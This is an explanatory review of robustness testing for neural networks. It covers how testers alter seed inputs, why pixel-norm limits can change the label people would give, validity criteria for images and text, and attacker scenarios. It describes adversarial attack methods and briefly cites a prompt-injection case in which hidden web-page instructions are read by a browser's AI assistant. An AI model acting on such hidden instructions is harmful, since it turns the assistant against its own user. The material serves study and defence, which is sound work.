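# Judging whether altered test inputs are still acceptable to people in robustness testing of neural networks

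## What robustness testing finds and why people must judge it

Robustness testing finds faults in neural networks. A tester changes an input slightly, runs the network again and checks whether the output has changed when it should have stayed the same. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one class from a fixed list. A classifier learns from labelled examples and may do very well on new pictures of the same kind, yet fail on pictures that look almost identical to them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes that people cannot see but that fool state-of-the-art networks with high probability. An input deliberately constructed to make a model answer wrongly is called an adversarial example, and robustness testing is largely a search for such inputs.

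In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) altered a picture of a horse from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour images in ten classes. They used AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attack programs. Their network, which had the highest robustness score for CIFAR-10 at the time, classified the altered picture as a dog. The usual scoring rule counts this as a failure because the picture is labelled "horse", but most people who looked at the altered picture also took it for a dog. The score does not distinguish between a mistake by the network and an alteration that stopped the picture from being a picture of a horse.

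### Where the expected answer comes from

Every test of this kind begins with a seed input, which somebody has already labelled correctly. The tester, or more often a program called a test generator, makes a change to the seed, called a perturbation. The network then classifies the altered input, and the tester compares its output with the seed's label. Nobody has labelled the altered input itself, so the tester is assuming that the seed's label still applies.

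The assumption addresses what software engineers call the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as the difficulty of telling a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A few lines of code can check that a sorting routine has put a list in order, but no comparable check exists for whether a picture shows a horse. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this is the reason for having the network at all, since anyone who already had a program that labelled every image correctly would not need to train an approximation of it.

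Testers can stay near an input whose label they know. Dunn and colleagues set this out formally. Let t(x, p) be the seed x after a change with settings p. A similarity constraint is a condition on p that, when met, ensures t(x, p) has the same correct label as x. Given such a constraint, any permitted change that moves the network's output away from the seed's label is a failing test. This conclusion depends on whether the constraint really does preserve the correct label. In practice, the tester picks a limit by hand, small enough that the change is nearly imperceptible.

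*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that human perception would ideally decide whether two inputs are close enough to share a label, but it uses a numerical measure of closeness because asking people about every input costs too much. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) found that the test generators they reviewed similarly make small changes to labelled seeds and assume that the label still applies. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of methods that try to exercise as much of a network's internals as possible, gives the resulting rule that a test fails when outputs diverge where the tester expects them to be consistent. The rule can therefore misjudge a test if that expectation is wrong.

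### Measuring the size of a change

The commonest limit uses a norm, a formula that turns a whole perturbation into a single number for its size. For a perturbation δ with components δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the usual family is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, the ℓp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, the norm approaches the size of the largest change to any single value, and this limit is written ℓ∞. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its norm is at most a fixed limit, ε.

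On CIFAR-10, the standard limit on changes to an image is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can move up or down by at most 8 steps. For example, if a pixel's red, green and blue values are 120, 200 and 64, changing them to 128, 192 and 70 is within the limit because they move by 8, 8 and 6 steps. Changing them to 129, 200 and 64 exceeds the limit because red moves by 9 steps, even though the other two values stay the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, and an attack can move all 3,072 values by up to 8 steps in whichever direction it chooses, which lets it draw shapes in the image.

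Different norms permit different pictures. Benchmarks also use a Euclidean limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under that limit, a single colour value could change by 127 of its 255 steps if all the others stayed the same. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the limit. Choosing a norm therefore means guessing which changes matter to people. The ℓ∞ norm remains the popular choice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and 98 of them were CIFAR-10 models tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

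### The formula behind attack and defence

Mądry and colleagues put attacking a network and defending it into one expression, which most later work has adopted. With the CIFAR-10 limit filled in, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is a seed, y is its label, and f_θ is the network with adjustable parameters θ. The loss L grows as the network's output for the altered input x + δ moves away from y. The inner maximum finds the permitted perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible, which is the attack. 𝔼 is the average over seeds and labels drawn from the data 𝒟. The outer minimum finds the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. This is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered inputs, usually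 with the seed's label kept. A robustness test needs only the inner maximum, with the network held fixed.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent. The method starts from a random perturbation within the limit. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value slightly in that direction, and trims back any value that has gone past the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 per image during training. Mądry and colleagues had earlier run the procedure from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better.

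Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly even when an attack is allowed to change them. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top-ranked model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

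Both figures for robust accuracy depend on the label y in the formula. The attack can change the picture but not the label, so the loss is always computed against "horse", even if the picture no longer shows one. Mądry and colleagues meant the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they named better notions of similarity as a direction for future research. Within the set, however, nothing in the attack's objective keeps the horse recognizable, and the attack can raise the loss for "horse" by making the picture look like a dog.

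### The label people would give

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents the human answer with a labelling function O, which assigns every possible input either one of the task's classes or the symbol ⊥, called the "garbage class". In handwritten digit recognition, O gives 3 for any scribble that people read as a 3, and ⊥ for a picture in which people can find no digit. The value of O for an input is its human label, and ⊥ means "cannot tell".

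An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input that belongs to none of its classes. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. If it is shown a car, it still returns an animal, whereas a well-written square-root function raises an error when given a negative number. If an attack has made a picture unrecognizable, any output from the network is wrong or meaningless, so counting that output as a failure shows nothing about how well the network recognizes animals.

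A network f makes a real error on an altered input x* when f(x*) ≠ O(x*). The standard test instead checks whether f(x*) ≠ O(x), using the label of the seed x. The two conditions are sure to agree when O(x*) = O(x), that is, when the perturbation is label-preserving. Tramèr and colleagues state this as the assumption underlying the usual definition of an adversarial example. They explain that researchers settled for that definition because the broader one needs O, which means asking people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, still prefer the broader definition and treat small changes to correctly handled inputs as a restricted special case.

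O is an idealisation because it gives one answer per input, whereas people disagree. Any actual test has to estimate O from a panel. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if more than 70% of their panel agreed on the same new label.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the network classified the seed correctly. After the seed is altered, the human label and the network's answer can each stay the same or change.

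| | Network keeps its answer | Network changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the seed's label** | Correct behaviour. The test records a pass. | Genuine fault. The test records a failure. |
| **People give another label, or cannot tell** | Missed fault if people now see another class; no correct answer exists if they cannot tell. The test records a pass. | False alarm. The test records a failure, but the reason it gives is wrong. |

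Testers have the upper row in mind when they design a test. The lower left cell contains invariance adversarial examples, in which people see a new class but the network's answer has not changed. Norm-bounded testing cannot detect these errors.

The lower right cell covers three cases. If people now see a dog and the network returns "dog", the network is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. If people see a dog and the network returns "frog", the network is wrong, but not for the recorded reason, since the original label, "horse", would also have been wrong. If people cannot tell what the picture shows, there is no correct class for the network to miss. All three count as false alarms here because none is evidence that the network changed a correct answer while that answer was still correct.

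Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team, along with the language model GPT-4, label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their network got wrong under attack. The labellers judged that 727 of these, about 28%, no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of the 727, about 280 images, the network and most of the human labellers chose the same new class. Three people is a small panel, and different people would produce different numbers, but the numbers would have to change a lot before the false alarms became negligible.

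Test generators that make larger changes can do much worse. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, compared three generators that synthesise whole images and then adjust them to make a network err. They asked people whether the original class was still present in the images, with "Unsure" among the possible answers. People said yes for 79% of the images from the team's own generator, HyNeA, 46% from GIFTbench and 29% from Mimicry. Yet in the automatic scoring for this task, every image from HyNeA and GIFTbench changed the network's answer, so a tester with only that score would have called the two equally effective. The study was small, with 20 usable responses, and GIFTbench could supply only two of the ten classes.

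How much invalid test inputs matter depends on what the tester wants to know. Dunn and colleagues, whose generator changes features such as shape and texture, cite earlier experiments in which people judged that around 80% of its images kept their label. They consider this high enough to reveal faults, and it is, because a few genuine failures show that a fault exists and someone can look through the images to find them. But it is not high enough to measure a failure rate or to compare two networks whose rates are a few percentage points apart.

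The same assumption is made outside image classification, where it sometimes holds well. In *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, three annotators checked 200 altered video-question pairs for each type of change. The original answer was still correct in 100% of cases after video compression and in 94.5% after misleading captions were added. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies similar tests to models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. Three expert annotators checked 500 altered arguments and found that 3.6% of those padded with extra steps were invalid. Video compression does not depend on the model under test, whereas the attack on the horse used the network's own gradient to find changes that would stop it returning "horse". That difference probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for these figures to prove it.

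All these checks concern whether a recorded failure is real or whether a type of change is safe to use. The missed faults in the lower left cell are harder to find because the test records them as passes. Bartoldson and colleagues showed their labellers only the 2,629 images the network got wrong, and assumed that people would agree with the network on the other 7,371.

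## Choosing what the change must preserve

Bartoldson and colleagues asked their labellers whether an altered picture still fitted its original label. A tester could also ask whether the picture looks real, or whether anyone would notice the alteration, and the same picture can pass on one question and fail on another. Researchers often use the word "validity" for several of these questions, so a reported validity rate of 80% could mean any of four things. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an altered text valid only if people give it the same label as the original. In the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, valid inputs must be both recognisable and natural. Weissl and colleagues consider cartoon-like pictures arguably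 invalid as tests even when the object is easy to identify, whereas Riccio and Tonella accept an extremely unrealistic, digitally altered dog if people can still see an animal.

### Five criteria

An altered input x* is *recognisable* if people can confidently assign it some label of the task, that is, if the human labelling function O gives O(x*) ≠ ⊥. A change is *label-preserving*, as before, if O(x*) = O(x). Sinvad, one of the test generators that Riccio and Tonella studied, turned a picture of the house number "5" into one that still looks like a real house number but that people read as "1". The new picture is recognisable, but the change is not label-preserving.

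Which of these two criteria a tester needs depends on where the expected answer comes from. If a change has turned another digit into a "1", the picture is useless to a tester who reuses the seed's label, because the network will be marked wrong for returning "1". It is still a good test if the tester asks people what it shows and uses their answer, "1", as the expected one. Asking people one question can check both criteria. The evaluation of *XMutant* (2025), a test generator that uses explanations of a network's decisions to guide its changes, counts a picture as valid if people answer with any digit and as label-preserving if they answer with the intended one.

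Label preservation also depends on how fine the labels are. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) start with several pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi, instead of altering a single picture. They then generate new pictures of the subject in other poses and places that make a classifier err. The user decides whether the new pictures must preserve one physical object, one individual or a whole class such as corgis. A picture of a different corgi would be an acceptable test for a classifier of dog breeds, but not for a system meant to find a lost pet.

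A change keeps the *same meaning* if people who compare the original with the altered version agree that both mean the same thing. This criterion applies mostly to text and is usually stricter than label preservation. For example, a film review can lose half of its comments on the acting and still be negative.

An input is *natural* if it does not look tampered with or machine-made. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a green lizard after six different attacks. One of them, Natural Color Fool, recolours regions of a picture, and it turned parts of this one a prominent, unrealistic red. The animal is still a lizard, so a classifier that only had to separate lizards from birds should still classify it correctly. But the photograph comes from ImageNet, a large collection in which "green lizard" is one of several lizard classes, so it is less clear whether a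 red one still belongs in that class.

Altered inputs are *unnoticeable* if people rate them as no more modified than unchanged ones, within a stated tolerance. Unnoticeability therefore depends on what the unchanged inputs look like, while naturalness depends only on how the altered input looks. An altered object in a virtual-reality scene can be unnoticeable among the other objects even though all of them look machine-made. Altered inputs can also look natural but be noticeable. Suppose people rate photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and altered ones average 0.5 while unchanged ones average 0.9. On average, they lean towards judging the altered photographs real, but the difference of 0.4 exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, so the alterations are noticeable.

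An unnoticeable change can still alter the label. For example, a generator could turn a hundred fives into ones that all pass for genuine house numbers. Gilmer and colleagues use a stricter term, "indistinguishable", for a change that people cannot detect when they compare the altered input with the original. Such a change preserves the label, because people have no grounds for labelling two pictures differently if they cannot tell them apart. The common word "imperceptible" can mean either that the altered input passes for genuine or that people cannot tell it apart from the original, and only the second meaning implies that the label is preserved.

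### Four constraints for text

A reader can see any change to a sentence by comparing it with the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that begins "Skip the film" and advises buying the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" switched a language model's verdict from negative to positive. The extra letter is visible, but the model has still plainly made a mistake.

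Morris and colleagues therefore replace indistinguishability with a list of constraints. An attack succeeds if it reaches its goal, such as a wrong classification, and the altered text satisfies every constraint Cᵢ(x, x*) that the attacker adopts. They distinguish four kinds of constraint and show how each can be broken by altering a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

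*Semantics* requires the altered text to mean the same as the original, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" violates it. *Grammaticality* limits grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker would need to meet this constraint, because a paper full of errors would be little use to them.

*Overlap* limits how many characters may differ. One measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Morris and colleagues illustrate a violation of this constraint with a version full of stray characters, in which "summer's" has become "5umm3r's". Overlap is the closest equivalent in text to a norm on pixels, and it can be just as poor a measure of what readers care about. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes only four edits and changes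 the meaning, while the garbled version takes nine and most readers could still work out the line.

*Non-suspicion* requires the text to appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means much the same as the original, but "gonna" first appeared in print about two centuries after Shakespeare. Non-suspicion corresponds to naturalness and depends on context. A sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

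Few attackers need to meet all four constraints. Attacks that misspell words don't preserve grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences don't preserve overlap with the original. An attack with fewer constraints tends to succeed more often, so comparing success rates is fair only if the attacks have the same constraints.

Many attacks include a semantics constraint to keep the correct answer unchanged, but Morris and colleagues point out that this can fail. Suppose the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. Changing Shakespeare's "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" changes the meaning but not the label. A tester who filtered by meaning would keep the first change and count the model as wrong for giving the new, correct label. The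 tester would also discard the second change, which is a valid test. The same problem is likely in any task where the label depends on how something is written, such as identifying an author or a dialect.

### A formal definition for images

Fazlija and colleagues combine several criteria in their definition of an "unrestricted adversarial example", an altered image whose change no norm on the pixel values limits. Let H(x) be the label that people most often give picture x. Let r and r* be people's average ratings of how modified the pictures look, r for unchanged pictures and r* for altered ones. The definition applies only to a seed x that has exactly one correct label, which the network f already gets right. The altered picture x* must then meet three conditions:

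$$H(x^*) = H(x)$$

$$f(x^*) \neq H(x^*)$$

$$|r^* - r| \le \Delta$$

The restriction on seeds stops an attacker from claiming success in two trivial ways. If the network already misclassified the seed, the attacker could leave the picture unchanged. If the picture shows both a cat and a sofa, the attacker could push the network from one correct answer to the other.

The first line is called semantic preservation, but it requires only label preservation, meaning that the label people choose most often must stay the same. This is a fairly weak condition. If 95 people in 100 call the seed a lizard, but only 40 do after the change and the rest scatter over a dozen other animals, the condition still holds. It also does not count people who cannot tell, unless that is one of the answers they can choose.

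The second line means that the attack has worked. It is the condition for a real error, with people's most common answer used in place of O(x*).

The third line is the unnoticeability requirement, with Δ as the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues use a scale from −2 to +2 and set Δ at 0.2, so if unchanged photographs average 0.9, altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1. Altered pictures are compared with unchanged ones from the same source, whatever their quality. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and inconsistent lighting, and an altered picture that reproduces these flaws can meet the condition without being a good photograph. Because the condition applies to the average across an attack's output, a few garish pictures can pass if many others are subtle. None of the six attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study met the condition.

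That study asked participants how modified each picture looked, not what it showed, so the ratings don't show whether the pictures met the first condition. This matters for an attack called ACA, which produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. People might find such an image convincing but disagree that the original's label still fits it.

### How the attacker's situation decides

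A real attacker rarely has to satisfy all these conditions. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can submit and who will see or hear it.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may want to evade a program that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The viewers must be able to follow the fight, but they are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping, added borders or a recording filmed from a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of change a content-preserving perturbation, because the video must still show that particular match. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know it has been altered and do not care as long as its meaning is the same.

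A spammer has more freedom, since any message that delivers the advertisement will do. The spammer may not start from a seed at all, and spammers do compose pictures from scratch to get text past filters. Readers have to understand the offer, but the picture can look as strange as the spammer likes. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-constrained input. They put malware in the same group, although its "content" is a program that has to run, which doesn't depend on human perception.

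An altered input must look natural when people are watching who would intervene if it did not. In another scenario, a group of people banned from a building try to get one member past a face-recognition camera while guards look on. The disguise must look like a real and mostly uncovered face, but it does not need to resemble the wearer's own, because the guards do not know the banned faces. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone at home has nobody watching, so the disguise does not even need to look human.

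Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which voice assistants acted on sounds that people could not understand. Unlike a classifier shown an unrecognisable picture, a voice assistant given meaningless noise has a correct response, which is to do nothing. Acting on the noise, for example by unlocking a door, is therefore a fault.

The choice of criterion can change whether a network is judged robust. Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that used ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues tested it with an attack that could change the background by any amount but had to leave alone every pixel close to the digit's strokes. The digit stayed legible, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a randomly placed line across the picture, needed a median of six attempts to find an error.

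Some attacks don't need to preserve anything about the original input. If a language model must never produce a certain kind of harmful text, that rule holds for every input, so an attacker can write anything. By contrast, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer depends on the picture.

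### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Attackers can often use visible changes, so research may not need to require that changes be unnoticeable. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an unaltered input, but found no compelling example. The popular example of a subtly altered stop sign did not convince them, because someone who wants self-driving cars to crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly argues that requiring changes to be invisible to people is an unnecessary complication when the attacker has to fool a machine.

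Evidence from practice also supports this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. In slides on that work, Apruzzese reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such attacks are absent, since a successful unnoticeable attack is the kind least likely to be reported, but the burden of proof remains with those who think they are common.

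One reply is that some attacks have to fool people as well as machines. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, phishing and hate speech are aimed at human readers. They cite a fake news story that evaded a detector but would hardly persuade anyone, because an attack had inserted invented names such as "Donald Hobo". This is a good argument for naturalness, but it does not show that readers must be unable to tell altered texts from unaltered ones. Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* describes a closer case, in which instructions are hidden in a web page where the browser's AI assistant can read them but the user cannot see them. However, these are hidden commands, not small changes to a labelled input. Gilmer and colleagues also grant that a less visible attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it.

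Small changes are better defended as a way of measuring networks than by the claim about attackers. A program can mark thousands of tests without asking anybody by reusing the seed's label, which Gilmer and colleagues call "label propagation". One of them, Ian Goodfellow, defends work on small changes as basic research that may later help with security. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a fixed limit lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary for robustness in general, but not sufficient. An attacker who may make any label-preserving change may also make tiny ones, so a network that fails on those is not safe. Passing them proves much less, as the experiment with digit backgrounds showed.

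### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Tests of reliability in the field have no attacker, so the altered inputs should resemble what the system will meet in use. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level noise better suited to security testing, because it rarely occurs unless a camera malfunctions. Small changes are still somewhat relevant here because sensors wear out, which *Adversarial Examples* gives as a reason to care about them. Weissl and colleagues' objection to cartoons also makes sense here, at least if the system will only see photographs. But looking natural is only a proxy for being likely to occur. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs that have blown over and pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs. A driving system may meet both, but a person judging the pictures on a screen might well suspect that someone had edited them.

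Certification here means a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters the network's answer. A program must be able to compute the set's boundary, so the set usually consists of all changes below a chosen limit, measured by a norm or, for text, by edit distance. Every change in the set must preserve the label, although people can inspect only a sample. If the set contains even one picture that people read as another class, the proof guarantees that the network will get that picture wrong.

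| Purpose of the test | Criterion for an acceptable change | What may change freely |
|---|---|---|
| Security: the audience cooperates with the attacker, as with pirated video or an illegal PDF | Same meaning for text; for video or pictures, the same particular content | Anything that leaves the content usable, however visible |
| Security: a message has to reach its readers, as with spam | Readers still understand the message | The starting point and the appearance |
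| Security: people who might intervene are watching, as with phishing or a disguise | Natural, with the attack's purpose intact | Distance from any original |
| Security: the attacker gains by passing among genuine inputs | Unnoticeable and label-preserving | Numerical size of the change |
| Security: nobody is watching, or the output is forbidden for every input | None | Everything |
| Reliability in the field, reusing the seed's label | Label-preserving and likely to occur in use | Visibility of the change |
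| Reliability in the field, with people labelling each altered input | Recognisable and likely to occur in use | The label as well |
| Certification | Label-preserving for every input in the set | Natural appearance |

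## Why a limit on the size of the change does not settle the question

Anyone who reuses the seed's label, or who wants a robustness certificate, needs every permitted change to preserve that label. The usual shortcut is to fix a size limit ε and assume that all smaller changes do so. This is still standard practice. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the common limit of 8/255 for CIFAR images.

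*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that even a perfect classifier can fail the test if a change within the size limit alters the picture's correct label. The classifier gives the new label, but the test still counts the old one as correct.

Researchers adopted pixel norms without first establishing that they match human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers, 27 of which used these norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, a fifth assumed without giving evidence that they match human perception well, and the rest gave no justification.

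### The smallest change that alters the label

Tramèr and colleagues explain what goes wrong by defining, for each seed x with label y, the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

The definition excludes ⊥, so changes that only make the picture unreadable do not count. In one example, a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If size means the number of changed pixels, ε*(x) for that 3 is at most 20.

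A limit just below ε*(x) would be ideal if every label-preserving change were smaller than every label-changing one. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the labelling function O if it has this property for every seed. Formally, whenever x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has a different one,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

Pixel norms do not match how people perceive changes to an image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a tennis ball. Adding noise with a Euclidean length of 24.3 makes almost no visible difference, while a slightly smaller change, of length 23.2, replaces the ball with a strawberry.

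No single limit works for this photograph. Suppose the strawberry picture is the closest one with a different label, so ε*(x) is 23.2. With a limit of 20, the noisy picture is outside the test, so a network can pass even if it is too sensitive and misclassifies that picture. With a limit of 25, a network passes only if it labels the strawberry a tennis ball, which makes it too insensitive. A limit of 23.5 allows both faults because it includes the strawberry and leaves out the noise.

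Setting the limit too large is worse than setting it too small, because it requires the network to misclassify some inputs, whereas a limit that is too small only misses faults that the network may not have. Testers also usually apply one ε to a whole dataset, although ε*(x) differs from seed to seed. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so the same ε can be too large for some seeds and too small for others.

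### Why an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

One remedy is to replace the norm with a distance aligned with people's labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier f with f(x) = O(x) for every input x. Their proof shows how to construct each from the other.

With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, ten labelled pictures, one of each digit, are enough to classify every new picture of a digit correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier measures the distance from the new picture to each of the ten and returns the label of the closest. If the new picture is a 7, alignment means that every other 7 is closer to it than any picture of a different digit, so the closest of the ten must be the 7. The same reasoning works for every digit.

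Conversely, a perfect classifier f gives an aligned distance. The distance between two pictures is 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different ones. Since f is always right, two pictures of the same digit are always closer together than two pictures of different digits. But anyone who had f would not need a distance to check the network's answers.

The lemma's standard for an aligned distance is very high. The distance has to put a tilted, scrawled 7 closer to a neat 7 than to any 1, however similar the scrawl's pixels are to those of a 1. A tester can manage with much less, such as a limit that lets through few changes that alter the label but rejects many harmless ones. The lemma rules out an easy way to get a distance that makes neither kind of mistake, but it does not rule out such a limit.

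### How often small changes altered people's labels

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only vision task on which researchers had made networks robust to fairly large changes.

They wrote a program that looked for small alterations to 100 test digits that would change the correct label. For each test digit, it tried small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size on training pictures of other digits, picked a close match, and altered the test digit to look more like it. One version limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 measure). It grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and kept only those needed to make a convincing new digit. Its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version could change every pixel, but by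 no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered test digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An altered digit counted as having a new label if 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

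| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% is less certain than the other figures. Jacobsen and colleagues reported an earlier version of the study, with 48 out of 100 in the text and 55% in the table. In the 2020 paper, the counts of changed, unchanged and undecided digits add up to 107.

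At 0.4, the difference between 37% and 88% suggests that the program missed many changes that were possible within the limit. A person could change the images so much within this limit because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. A white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while part of the black background beside it rises from 0 to 0.4 to form a new stroke, so the old stroke is barely brighter than the new one.

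### A correct certificate for a network that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that other researchers had certified at ε = 0.4. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, the certificate proves that the network returns the digit's test label for every picture within that limit.

On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network returned the seed's label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. People had given new labels to 37% of the first group and 88% of the second, so a classifier that always repeated the seed's label would have agreed with them about as often as the network did.

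The certificate is still mathematically correct. For a certified seed x with test label y, it proves that

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.4$$

This statement does not include the human label O(x + δ). To conclude that the network is right on all these pictures, one also has to assume that O(x + δ) = y, and the people in the study showed that this is often false.

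Networks without certificates had the same problem. Binary-ABS, a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the picture, had a published robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4. When people gave a new label to a digit altered within that limit, Binary-ABS agreed with them 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network with no defence.

Jacobsen and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a simple classifier that first sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing new strokes with a brightness of 0.4, people can see the grey strokes and read a 4. The classifier turns those strokes black before identifying the digit, so it still labels the image a 1. It is very robust by the usual measure, since almost no change below 0.5 affects its answer. A more extreme example is a classifier that returns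 the same digit for every picture. No change can alter its answer, so it never shows the kind of fault that robustness tests are designed to detect.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem

A network can be far too insensitive to changes in its input and still do well on ordinary test pictures, because the data may contain hardly any pictures that lie between two classes. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an unlimited number of them might not include the altered digits they made.

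They use a made-up task to show how this could happen. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1 and is generally almost unrelated to the label. But whoever prepared the dataset threw out unusual inputs, and among those that remain, x₂ nearly always has the same sign as x₁.

A network that uses only x₂ will get almost every test input right. No change smaller than 1 can flip the sign of x₂, so the network also has almost perfect robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 flips the sign of x₁ and therefore the true label, so an attacker who stays within the 0.99 limit can make the network wrong on every input. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST has a similar feature, the number of bright pixels. This number is probably a poor guide to whether a digit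 is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after changes of up to 0.4.

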